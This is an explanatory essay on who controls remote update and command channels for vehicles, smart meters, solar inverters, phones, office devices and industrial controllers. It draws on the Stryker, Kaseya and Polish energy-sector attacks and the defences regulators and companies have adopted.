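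Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the maker to protect updates against tampering, record which software each type of vehicle runs, and check that a change will not make the vehicle unsafe. If an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or to a safe state. If installing while driving would be dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation. The user must be able to learn about the update beforehand, but the regulation gives no general right to refuse it. It also does not require makers to divide the power to sign updates among several keys, as the vehicle update design Uptane does.

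The European Union has applied both regulations to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. They cover buses as well as cars. Britain has more recently adopted them into its own law, according to Beyond the Vote. Older vehicles can stay on the road without meeting them.

These rules make it harder for an outsider to get into an update channel, but they do little to limit the maker's own access. Breivik and Tjomsland note that the buses Norway had bought so far met every official requirement, and that the authorities wrote those requirements when they took suppliers' good faith for granted. A maker can comply fully and still be able to change the software that controls a bus's battery, and an intruder who took over the maker's systems would gain the same ability.

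The United States has instead restricted suppliers. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars cars from the American market if certain of their systems come from companies linked to China or Russia. The ban applies from model year 2027 to software that connects a car to the outside world or drives it automatically, and from model year 2030 to the connection hardware. Software written before 17 March 2026 may stay in use if no such company maintains or alters it after that date. Model year 2027 cars are already on sale, so the software ban has begun to apply under the rule's timetable. The rule covers only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which excludes city buses.

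Europe has no equivalent, but pressure for one is growing. AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026) reports that on 4 November more than a dozen members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to assess whether cars made by the Chinese company BYD are a security threat. They suggested that public bodies might have to stop buying the cars. The US military had banned BYD vehicles from its Kadena air base in Japan the month before.

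Restrictions by country of origin address the risk that a foreign government orders a maker to misuse its update channel, but they do much less to prevent a break-in. The 2017 flaws that Hughes found were in an American company's servers, and the American rule would not have kept any of that company's cars off the road.

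## Electricity meters and solar inverters

An electricity supplier can cut off homes with a command because many smart meters already contain a remote disconnect, whereas a bus maker would probably have to send new software to stop a fleet. For solar inverters, the company with remote access is usually the manufacturer, which may be on another continent and isn't responsible for keeping the grid running.

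### Why meters contain a switch

Utilities wanted the switch mainly to deal with customers who don't pay. *Smart meter security*, a September 2011 survey by Anderson and Fuloria, describes the older routine, in which the company obtained a court order and sent a team to replace the customer's meter with a prepayment one. With a smart meter, the company can make the change from its office. A prepayment meter needs a switch to cut the supply when the credit runs out.

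Prepayment had already roughly halved the cost of collecting payments in South Africa, from about 10% of turnover to about 5%. After apartheid, the country set out to connect more than two million homes within five years, and many of the new customers had no postal address or credit rating.

Who may operate the switch depends on how a country organises its electricity market. In Italy the dominant utility, Enel, had installed more than 32 million smart meters by 2011. Germany let each customer choose a separate company to run the meter, although energy retailers then bought many of these companies. In Britain the right belongs to the customer's current supplier. A British supplier's commands therefore reach only its own customers, whereas a dominant national utility may be able to reach most of a country.

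### Anderson and Fuloria's argument

Ross Anderson was professor of security engineering at Cambridge, and Shailendra Fuloria was a doctoral student there whose research was funded by the engineering company ABB. They had warned about the danger of the switch in a 2010 conference paper, *Who controls the off switch?*, and their survey discusses that danger as part of the economics of metering. They argue that systems are much harder to protect when the people involved want different things.

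An energy retailer wants to collect debts cheaply and sell a lot of energy. It would like to move customers who fall behind on their bills to prepayment and keep prosperous customers on credit, because people who pay by monthly direct debit hardly notice what they use. The retailer does have a reason to reduce demand at peak times, when electricity may cost it more on the wholesale market than its customers pay.

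The state wants people to use less energy. South African households used about 10% less after moving to prepayment, so a government facing a shortage might require everyone to prepay, which would cut the retailers' sales. The state also has to keep the country supplied during a war. Countries at war often bomb each other's power stations, and a switch in every meter might let an enemy cut off the electricity by computer instead. Anderson and Fuloria thought that activists or organised criminals might also try this.

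The retailer saves money on site visits by using a meter's remote switch, but the whole country would bear most of the cost if somebody misused it. A retailer that weighs only its own costs will therefore probably spend too little on protecting the switch. Utilities also had no experience of defending themselves against capable opponents.

Recovery would be slow. Anderson and Fuloria expected that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house and replace the meters or their keys. Meanwhile, the government would probably let any competent person bypass a dead meter. The survey describes a small precedent in Soweto, where customers discovered a fault that gave them free credit and the utility had to replace 55,000 meters. Replacing 100 million meters across Europe would cost perhaps $20 billion and take five years.

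Government orders for companies to improve their security can backfire, and the survey gives an American example. Regulators required extra protection for "critical" equipment, which included power stations able to start up without help from the grid. Some owners of coal-fired stations removed the diesel generators that made this possible. Their stations no longer counted as critical, and the grid became harder to restart after a blackout.

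Anderson and Fuloria wanted engineers to design security into the system from the beginning. They proposed that each meter sign its readings and send them to the utility unaltered, so that nobody would have to trust the equipment in between. That equipment might include a home gateway, which lets household appliances respond to changes in the price of electricity. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wanted a heavily protected gateway. Anderson and Fuloria preferred a simple one that the household could switch off by hand if malicious software got into it, which would also make it a less attractive target.

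The manual override is a good example of a local veto, but it protects only the appliances behind the gateway. Switching off the gateway does not restore power to a household that its supplier has disconnected at the meter. The survey also covers incentives much better than likelihood. Its worst case assumes that one intrusion could reach most of a country's meters. Whether it could depends on how many companies can disconnect meters remotely and what limits their commands. There seems to be no public record of an intruder disconnecting homes on a large scale through their meters.

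### Why switching homes together troubles a grid

The wires of an electricity grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce very nearly what customers are using at each moment. Europe's grids run at 50 cycles a second. If consumption suddenly falls, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. If consumption jumps, they slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls correct this by adjusting the generators' output, but this takes time. If the frequency strays too far, generators and other equipment disconnect to prevent damage, which can make the imbalance worse.

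Ordinary switching rarely causes trouble because it mostly cancels out, with one family turning on an oven while another turns one off. If each of *n* homes varies its consumption by a typical amount *s*, independently of the others, the total varies by about *s* × √*n*. If all the homes change together, it varies by *s* × *n*. For 10,000 homes, the total varies by about 100 times as much as a single home when the changes are independent, and by 10,000 times as much when the homes change together.

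Grid operators can cope with some simultaneous changes if they can plan for them. British engineers have long prepared for people switching on kettles when a popular television programme ends, because they know the schedule. Operators restoring power after a blackout reconnect one area at a time so that demand does not return all at once. When a change is unexpected, they have only the reserves that are already running.

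### Random delay

One way to reduce the danger of many meters switching at once is to make them switch at different times. *Delay Makes a Difference* (Temple, Chen and Tippenhauer, 2013) proposes adding a random delay to each disconnection or reconnection. It assumes that an attacker has already issued the commands and examines how much a delay could still limit the damage.

The version they favoured uses a geometric delay. In each short interval, the meter acts with a fixed probability *p* and otherwise waits for the next interval. The chance that it acts in interval *k* is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1), and the average wait is 1/*p* intervals. In a hypothetical example with one-minute intervals and a *p* of 1/60, the average wait is an hour. Ten minutes after a command to the whole fleet, about 15% of the meters would have acted.

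*Delay Makes a Difference* reports two benefits of delays. The total load on the grid changes more slowly, which gives the automatic controls time to respond, and the utility may be able to detect the attack and stop it before it finishes. In tests against what the paper calls "sophisticated attack scenarios", a geometric delay could greatly reduce an attack's magnitude with little effect on the utility's daily work.

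The first benefit does not depend on anyone noticing the attack, but the second requires people who are watching and can still cancel the commands, which Viasat's engineers could not do in time. A delay slows a takeover but does not limit its reach, because every meter eventually acts if no one intervenes. The meter itself must impose the delay, since an intruder who controls the central system could skip one imposed there. The utility therefore has to protect the meter's firmware at least as carefully as the switch.

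The claim about daily work is plausible for disconnections, because a supplier collecting a debt can wait an hour. A customer who has just paid to be reconnected will be less willing to wait. The British government's 2015 draft set a target of 30 seconds for both cutting and restoring supply, which a random delay of even a few minutes would miss. But Britain already requires such a delay for home electric-car chargers. Under regulations made in 2021, they must wait a random time of up to ten minutes by default, though the driver can override the delay.

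### Britain's safeguards

British meters do not use the internet. DCC's *Britain's secure smart meter network* describes a closed communications system with two layers of encryption, in which DCC cannot read the most important data. DCC says the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, guided and endorsed the network. Each meter model also needs a security certificate, and NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic Electricity Smart Metering Equipment* (2021) lists the features, tests and conditions of use it must satisfy. Certificates expire, so makers have to resubmit their meters.

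The closed network keeps out outsiders, but suppliers have legitimate access to it. The Smart Energy Code, the rulebook for DCC and the energy companies, therefore divides the work of sending a critical command such as a disconnection. The supplier sends DCC a request. DCC translates it into the meter's format and returns it to the supplier, which checks that the translation matches the request and signs the translation. DCC then makes its own checks, adds an authentication code and passes the command to the meter, which verifies both the signature and the authentication code. DCC does not hold the suppliers' signing keys, so an intruder who controlled only DCC's systems could not make a meter accept a disconnection.

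Anderson and Fuloria wrote their survey when Britain was still planning DCC, which they described as a monopoly that would control all 52 million of the country's electricity and gas meters. The system Britain built partly addresses their concern, because DCC carries the commands but cannot issue the critical ones by itself. Anderson and Fuloria also correctly doubted that the government could set up the system in the 18 months it had allowed, which ended in September 2014. DCC began operating in November 2016.

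The signatures offer less protection if an intruder takes over a supplier's systems, because the intruder's commands would be validly signed. The code includes anomaly checks for this case. Each supplier sets thresholds for how many commands of a given kind it expects to send in a period, and DCC sets its own. When the number exceeds a threshold, DCC holds the commands and contacts the supplier.

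Whoever controls a supplier's system may therefore be able to disconnect some homes, but DCC, a separate company, should stop the commands before they reach most of the supplier's customers. The number of homes disconnected depends on the thresholds, and a high threshold gives very little protection. When DCC checks the commands, a telephone call to someone its staff know is better than a query to the system that sent them. Households cannot refuse a disconnection.

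### Inverters and their makers

Solar inverter makers commonly keep a remote connection to their products so that owners can see the power output in an app, technicians can diagnose faults, and the makers can send updates and new settings. In *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, a 2026 commentary for the International Energy Agency, Levi, Paoli and colleagues discuss this remote access together with who makes the equipment.

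Who supplies a country's inverters is a separate question from who can reach them remotely. A country that bought all its inverters from a friendly neighbour could still be exposed if somebody broke into the neighbour's servers, while inverters bought from a rival could be fairly safe if nobody outside the country could send them anything.

Enphase's retrofit in Hawaii showed that a maker can change the settings of hundreds of thousands of units in a day. Makers can stop inverters too. Reuters reported in 2025 that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, during a commercial dispute between the Chinese maker Deye and the American company Sol-Ark. Reuters could not establish how many units stopped. Customers lost the use of their equipment, though the case involved no intruder and did not cause a blackout.

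Grid operators often know little about who can reach these devices. PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* cites a report saying that the cloud servers behind inverters "are assumed to be commonly hosted outside the EU". It is worrying that the researchers had to assume this.

Langerová, an expert quoted in PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*, considers cloud systems the main source of risk and remote access the main issue. She regards Russia as more aggressive towards Europe than China is, but points out that attackers from any country could exploit weaknesses in the inverters already installed. The article also reports that the public database of known software flaws lists tens of entries for the leading Western and Chinese makers, and that a 2019 Chinese law bans remote control of devices in China's power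 grid.

### The European Commission's restrictions

The European Commission has mostly addressed who makes the equipment. In December 2025 it identified solar inverters as a high-risk dependency, and in January 2026 it began to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said then that relying on very few suppliers could "pose a significant security risk".

The first binding step came in April 2026, when the EU moved to require projects that use its funds to exclude inverters from high-risk suppliers. pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that the EU was "already facing concrete risks that require immediate mitigation". The rule covers loans from the European Investment Bank and, according to ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including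 Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS*, applies to wind and battery projects as well as solar. The listed countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China sells Europe inverters in large numbers.

Projects already in preparation could continue under the earlier rules if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted them for decision before 1 November. Projects outside the EU with no link to its grid have until 15 April 2027 to phase out the inverters. The Commission can make exceptions, for example where a project would otherwise be delayed by more than a year.

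*EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* (Pacheco, 2026) reports an EU official's reasons for the move. The official said that several member states had supplied evidence, some of it classified, and that the listed countries could in the worst case cause blackouts. Outsiders can't check the classified evidence. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU rejected the idea that Beijing would use energy as a weapon and asked the EU not to discriminate between suppliers.

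The rule leaves existing systems in place, as DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) notes, so it does nothing about the remote connections to inverters already on European roofs. Private buyers who don't use EU money can also keep installing the same models. Officials told Pacheco that the rule was a "first step".

Some governments have gone further. Lithuania has banned remote access from China to the systems that manage its solar, wind and storage sites. Poland, where attackers struck energy sites in December 2025, was considering national measures, according to Freedom 96.9's *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*. A Polish official said the answer to a proven threat "should be a total ban". The United States restricted all new models of foreign-made inverter from 28 July 2026, except those that the Department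 of Homeland Security or the Department of Defense conditionally approves.

By December 2026 the EU's funding rule fully applied to new grid-connected projects. Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had refused to postpone the 1 November deadline despite warnings from investors and the industry. The broader law was unfinished. pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) explains that the draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act recommends a compulsory phase-out of high-risk suppliers from 5G networks but only names solar as a priority for further assessment. That assessment could lead to an EU-wide ban. The German article *Chinesische Wechselrichter und Batteriezellen* (2026) described the further restrictions as still under discussion in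 late November.

### Cost and supply

The solar industry objects mostly to the timing of the rule. In S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026), Jan Krčmář, who runs the Czech Solar Association, accepted the reasons for the rule but wanted the Commission to study each country separately and introduce it in phases. Some countries use little EU money and already have European manufacturers with local offices and service centres. Others, including Czechia, depend more on Chinese suppliers, and their developers may have to redesign projects.

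The Commission also made planning harder by not publishing its guidance in full, a gap that the law firm CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* pointed out. SolarPower Europe, the industry's main lobby group, said the lack of written rules was itself delaying projects, according to TaiyangNews' *SolarPower Europe Seeks Clarity On EU Inverter Funding Ban*.

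The extra cost of changing supplier looks modest. The Commission estimates that inverters make up about 5% of the cost of a large solar installation and that changing supplier would raise the total by less than 2%. Cormac Gilligan, an analyst at S&P Global, expects European inverters to cost perhaps 10% to 20% more. That would add 0.5% to 1% to the cost of a project, which fits the Commission's figure, though redesign and delay would add more.

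Supply is a harder question because Chinese companies made more than 80% of the inverters shipped to Europe in 2025. Gilligan puts European demand at about 60 gigawatts in 2026 and thinks factories in Europe could supply more than 50 of them, with up to another 100 available from elsewhere, including the United States, the Middle East and India. Similarly, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects suppliers outside the high-risk group to have more than 150 gigawatts of capacity available to Europe by the end of 2027, according to figures Energy Global published in November 2026.

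Wood Mackenzie nevertheless thinks the restrictions could cut solar and storage installations in Central and Eastern Europe by at least 5% through 2030. More projects there depend on EU money, and Chinese companies have built the local sales and repair services. Buyers in the region told the consultancy that capacity on paper did not mean they could get the products locally.

European manufacturers disagree. Their association, ESMC (2026), says that Western companies can already meet demand in every part of the market at competitive prices. ESMC's members stand to gain from the restriction, and its own survey, reported by Renewable Energy Industry, partly supports the objectors. The six companies it covers had about 10 gigawatts of inverters installed across six Eastern European countries, but only around 74 employees in Poland, where they were strongest. They said they could expand there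 within three months.

The rule also affects a fairly small part of the market. Wood Mackenzie estimates that it will cover just over 21 gigawatts of demand between 2027 and 2030, or just over 5 a year. Gilligan's estimate is higher, at around 20% of projects. On either estimate, most new European inverters could still come from China. This narrow scope is part of why the rule's cost is bearable, but it also leaves most of the risk in place.

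### Countries or individual suppliers

The funding rule treats every inverter maker headquartered in China as high-risk because it classes China as high-risk. Under a draft that emerged in September 2026, the EU might instead assess each supplier, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that in October an expert group advising the Commission called for restrictions on high-risk suppliers' components and software in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems.

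Judging companies by country makes sense if the fear is that a government will order a company to misuse its access, because even a company with a good record may have no choice. Buyers can also apply the method quickly, without inspecting anything. But it treats careful and careless companies alike, and it gives a Chinese maker no reason to move its servers to Europe or let customers block remote access, since neither would change the result.

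Judging suppliers one by one could reward those changes, but it would be slower, and companies would surely challenge the decisions. The Commission would have to show why one Chinese maker was acceptable and another was not, perhaps using evidence it could not publish. If the criteria are ownership and the law of the home country, the list of suppliers may closely match the list of countries.

Both methods sort companies by how far Europe trusts them, but an intruder, whether a person or an autonomous AI, could take over a trusted company's servers. In *Stromnetz und Cybersicherheit*, the Swiss solar association Swissolar instead supports a recommendation from the country's national test centre for cybersecurity that authorities and grid operators set binding security standards for inverters, makers' cloud systems and remote maintenance, wherever the equipment comes from. Lithuania's ban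 still depends on nationality, but it removes remote access and so also protects equipment already installed. Replacing every Chinese inverter in Europe would take many years, while an operator can cut off a remote connection much sooner, provided it has another way to install security fixes.

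## Phones, office computers and industrial devices

Cutting a solar inverter's remote connection is a sensible precaution because the inverter keeps producing electricity without it. A phone is nearly useless without a connection, so phone owners have to rely on the companies that control the updates. iPhone owners rely on fewer of these companies than Android owners do.

### Who controls phone updates

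Apple makes the iPhone, writes its operating system, signs each new version and sends it straight to the phones. Network operators may test a version before its release, but they can't withhold it from their customers. Apple alone can therefore change the operating system on well over a billion phones. Owners can decline an update or turn off automatic installation, but few would know which version to refuse, and anyone who refuses every update misses security fixes.

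This concentration makes Apple an obvious target for government pressure. In February 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would have rejected an operating system signed by anyone else. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone.

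No single company issues operating system updates for all Android phones, as Apple does for iPhones. Google writes the core of the operating system and gives it to phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi. Each maker adapts it to its own models, signs the result with its own key and sends it to its phones. Some network operators, particularly in the United States, also test and approve new versions for the phones they sell. An intruder with Samsung's signing key could sign software that Samsung's phones, roughly a fifth of those sold worldwide, would accept, but Xiaomi's phones would reject it.

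The drawback is that a security fix may reach an Android phone weeks or months after Google publishes it, and makers stop updating some cheap models after a few years. Google has responded by updating some components of the operating system directly, which it has been able to do since Android 10, released in 2019. It also updates Google Play services, usually without asking the owner. This background program has wide permissions, and many apps depend on it.

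Google can change privileged software on nearly every Android phone sold outside China, although it can't replace the entire operating system on a Samsung phone. In 2021 it counted more than three billion active Android devices. A reform that made Android phones safer also left control over them less divided than the number of phone makers suggests.

| Party | iPhone | Android phone |
|---|---|---|
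| Platform owner | Apple signs and sends every system update | Google supplies the core system and updates some components directly |
| Phone maker | Apple | Adapts, signs and sends the main system updates |
| Network operator | May test a version but can't block it | Sometimes approves updates for the phones it sells |
| Employer, on a phone it owns | Can delay an update for up to 90 days or set a deadline | Can usually postpone an update for 30 days or have it install automatically |

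An employer can decide when a phone installs a new operating system, but it can't write one. It has much more power over office computers. Microsoft signs Windows updates, but a company's management console can install almost any other program on the company's laptops and run it with full permissions.

### Remote lock and wipe

Apple and Google both let owners lock or erase a lost phone from another device. A modern phone encrypts its contents, so it can erase them in seconds by destroying the key. The phone still works once somebody sets it up again, but the data can be restored only from a backup. A phone that is switched off when the command is sent will erase itself when it next connects, unless someone has cancelled the command.

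These features depend on the owner's account, so anyone who gets into it can use them. In August 2012 intruders took over the Apple account of Mat Honan, a technology journalist, and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. The account gave them control over all the devices Honan used, but no one else's.

An employer can use its console to erase data from thousands of devices with the same command. How much it can erase from a phone depends on how the employee enrolled the phone. If the phone keeps work in a separate area, the employer can typically erase only that area. If the employee enrolled the entire phone, the employer may be able to erase everything on it, including family photographs, even if the employee paid for the phone.

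### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026 an attack disrupted computers worldwide at Stryker, an American company with 56,000 employees that makes hospital equipment. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that day that Stryker had sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. An unnamed source told Krebs that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, which Stryker used to manage its devices, to send a remote wipe command to every connected device.

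One employee told the *Irish Examiner* that colleagues with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had lost everything on them. If so, those colleagues had presumably enrolled their phones in a way that gave Stryker control of the whole device.

A group called Handala claimed responsibility and described the attack as revenge for a missile strike on an Iranian school. The security company Palo Alto Networks links the group to Iran's intelligence ministry.

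Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. It also claimed to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, although the company's website listed employees in only 61, so its numbers deserve little trust. Press reports put the total at about 80,000 devices. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors on 30 April that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive.

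Lobo counted only laptops, so the figure of 80,000 could also be right if the rest were phones and other computers. A total of 200,000 is hard to believe, even allowing for servers and shared machines, because it would mean more than three devices for every employee. But Lobo's 40,000 laptops alone amount to about seven for every ten employees, so the console was very probably a single point of control over Stryker's office computers.

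Stryker confirmed in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack had disrupted its internal Microsoft systems and interrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. It first said it had found no malware, but on 23 March it corrected this, saying the intruders had used a malicious file, which could not spread, to run commands and hide their activity. A regulatory filing copied by Boardroom Alpha described the damage more broadly, as affecting the corporate network, "including but not limited to the Microsoft environment".

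CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, supported the reports about the console on 18 March, when it cited the Stryker attack in an alert about the misuse of legitimate management software. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to the alert.

Stryker's products kept working. Its defibrillators and hospital beds operate independently of the company's network, its surgical robot has no connection, and some of its hospital software runs on Amazon's and Google's cloud systems. This separation limited the attack's reach, much as the partition in Viasat's network did. If one console had managed both the laptops and the medical equipment, a single login might have put patients in direct danger.

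Stryker acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some operations because implants made for individual patients were late. Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Stryker had restored most of its manufacturing by late March. Whooley (2026), in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*, reports that the company declared itself fully operational in a filing on 9 April, just over four weeks after the attack. An administrator can send a wipe command in moments, but somebody then has to set up every wiped laptop again. Stryker presumably also had to secure the console before it could safely use it for that work.

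The attack hurt Stryker's finances, but the company has not published a total cost. First-quarter sales grew by only 2.6%, to $6 billion, after growing by at least 10% in every quarter of 2025. An analyst quoted by MedTech Dive estimated that sales were about $317 million below forecasts. Adjusted earnings per share fell by 8.5%. According to MarketBeat, Stryker's finance chief blamed this partly on the attack and partly on tariffs and interest costs.

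Stryker kept its forecast for the year and expected to recover the delayed business. Second-quarter sales then rose 9.4% to $6.6 billion (Cortigiano, 2026, *Stryker's net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B*). That is slightly below the company's growth rate in 2025, so customers had evidently returned, but there is little sign of a large batch of postponed orders.

CISA's main advice was to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. In Intune, the rule can also cover changes to administrators' permissions, which makes it harder for an intruder to bypass it by creating a more powerful account. CISA also recommended stronger login checks and giving administrators only the permissions their jobs require, including limits on which devices they can manage. With such limits, an intruder with a stolen login might be able to erase the laptops in one office but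 not those in the rest of the company.

Device wipes, like mass commands to Viasat's modems, should be rare enough for a second administrator to review. Requiring this review is a much weaker protection if an intruder controls two administrators' accounts, or if the second administrator approves requests without reading them. A cap on the number of devices that anyone can wipe in an hour would help in both cases. The anomaly thresholds in Britain's meter network similarly limit what someone can do with a supplier's genuine signature.

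The attackers' use of a genuine command also made some common defences less useful. Security software on a laptop looks for malicious programs, but the laptop is supposed to carry out a wipe command from the company's own console. As with a British meter, the command works the same way no matter who sends it, so an autonomous AI with the same login would have had the same power.

### The Kaseya attack

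Stryker's console managed only Stryker's devices, but a managed service provider's console can reach the computers of all its customers. Many small businesses, such as dentists' offices and restaurants, have no computer staff and hire one of these providers to look after their computers.

Many providers use VSA, a management program from the American company Kaseya. In 2021, some ran it on their own servers and others used Kaseya's cloud version. On 2 July that year, attackers used VSA to spread ransomware, which encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment to unlock them.

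According to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*, the attackers exploited flaws in VSA to get past the login on servers that customers ran themselves. They then used VSA's normal functions to send the ransomware to the computers it managed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* gives the same account.

Kaseya (2021) announced on 5 July that attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers. All its customers together managed between 800,000 and a million other businesses, of which 800 to 1,500 had been hit. Both shares are below 0.2%, but the attackers reached an average of 16 to 30 other businesses through each breached customer, without having to break into each business separately.

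The total of 35,000 makes the attack look smaller than it was, because it appears to include customers of Kaseya's other products. DIVD, a Dutch institute whose researchers look for software flaws, counted more than 2,200 VSA servers reachable from the internet, according to the consultancy Kroll. If each breached customer ran one server, the attackers got into 2% to 3% of those servers. Kaseya also made its estimate over an American holiday weekend, when many offices were closed, and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that it was too early to know the true number. John Hammond of the security company Huntress independently counted at least 1,000 affected businesses, according to CBS News.

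One of those businesses was the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which closed most of its 800 shops for the weekend because their tills had stopped working. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported victims in at least 17 countries.

Kaseya shut down its cloud servers within an hour of the first warnings, although it found no evidence that the attackers had reached any of its cloud customers. It could not shut down the servers that customers ran themselves, so it asked the customers to do so. By Sunday the number of these servers reachable from the internet had fallen from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140. This local veto worked on a large scale because each customer could switch off its own server.

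The timing of the attack was deliberate, but it was also unlucky. DIVD's *Kaseya Case Update* (2021) explains that DIVD researchers had already found severe flaws in VSA and reported them to Kaseya, and were in regular contact with the company.

The shutdown left service providers without their usual way of managing computers. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* advised the providers' customers to install security fixes by hand in the meantime and to keep backups disconnected from their networks. Kaseya released a repaired version on 11 July and had its cloud service running again the next morning. According to Kaseya's *Updates Regarding VSA Security Incident* (2021), on 21 July the company obtained a key that could unlock the encrypted files, nearly three weeks into the recovery for businesses without backups. Kaseya said the key came from a third party and that it had not paid a ransom.

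The Justice Department charged a Ukrainian, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, with the attack. A court later sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison for more than 2,500 ransomware attacks, according to the department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*.

The Kaseya attack and poisoned vendor updates such as the one at SolarWinds are both supply-chain compromises, meaning that the intruders reached victims through a supplier the victims trusted. In the SolarWinds attack, unlike the Kaseya one, the maker itself signed the malicious code and sent it out with its own update, so the intruders gained the reach of its whole update channel.

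Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had altered the code of VSA, its program for installing software on other computers. The attackers instead took over some customers' copies of it. A customer who checked Kaseya's signature on VSA would have found nothing wrong, because the program was genuine. The attackers had to get into each customer's server separately, so a customer who switched off the server in time was safe.

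Letting customers run their own servers limited the attack on Kaseya, since an intruder who had taken over its cloud service might have reached far more businesses at once. It also slowed the repair, because each of those customers had to install the fix, whereas Kaseya could repair its cloud servers itself.

### Why industrial devices are different

Factories, power stations and waterworks depend on controllers, small computers that open valves, start motors and check for faults. Operators update them much less often than people update phones, because installing new firmware usually means restarting the controller, which may require stopping the machinery. Many operators therefore wait for a planned shutdown, which may come only once a year. They also need to test the new firmware with their own equipment first, since a small change in timing that nobody would notice on a phone could disrupt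 a production line.

Miettinen, van Oorschot and Sadeghi point out in *Baseline Functionality for Security and Control of Commodity IoT Devices* (2018) that some devices last 10 to 20 years and may outlive their makers. They add that some updates are irreversible, so a faulty one can ruin a device permanently. They want owners to decide, independently of the maker, which updates their devices install. The paper mainly concerns household and other inexpensive devices, but industrial operators have the same reasons to want that choice, and they more often have it.

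Industrial devices are rarely updated, so a maker often can't change a whole fleet overnight. This makes the maker's update channel a weaker point of control than Apple's. The command channel may still be fast, because operators supervise many unstaffed sites remotely and need to switch equipment on and off.

The greatest disadvantage of industrial devices, compared with phones and office computers, is that they are harder to recover. If a controller no longer starts or has lost its connection, nobody can repair it remotely, and a technician may have to drive to the site with a replacement. Office staff also had to repair many computers by hand after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, but most of those computers were in staffed buildings.

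### The attack on Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a cold, snowy spell, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

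The attackers damaged equipment in the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. Most of the affected farms used the same family of controllers to communicate with the grid operator. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto these controllers, which made them restart endlessly. At other farms, they deleted files the controllers needed. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults.

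The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity, as Enercon's turbines had after the Viasat attack. CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. It also found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

Some of the controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, but operators had to switch the check on, and none had. Even switched on, the check might not have been enough, because it had a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version. A security feature that operators must switch on can go unused for years, particularly where they seldom touch equipment that works.

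The attackers damaged the devices site by site, automating some of the work, and did not need a manufacturer's update channel. The attack is therefore good evidence of what corrupted firmware does to industrial equipment, but weak evidence that anyone could reach a manufacturer's entire fleet at once.

At the large heat and power plant, the attackers had gained privileged accounts and tried to erase the computers by distributing a wiping program through the central system that managed the plant's Windows machines. Security software detected and blocked the program, and customers kept their heating. Stryker's laptops had no similar protection against the wipe command, which was a built-in function rather than a suspicious program.

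The attackers did more damage at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* first disclosed this part of the attack in August 2026. The attackers stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Within about half an hour, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the plant's programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

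The attackers remained in the network for more than two hours after the repairs began, and could perhaps have interfered with them. At first the plant's managers didn't suspect an attack. They assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake. Resetting the controllers erased records that might have helped the investigation, which took more than three months. One damaged device never started again, even after a factory reset.

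The attackers had reached this plant through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. CERT Polska advised companies to block unnecessary contact between devices on such a network and to trust the network no more than they trust the internet.

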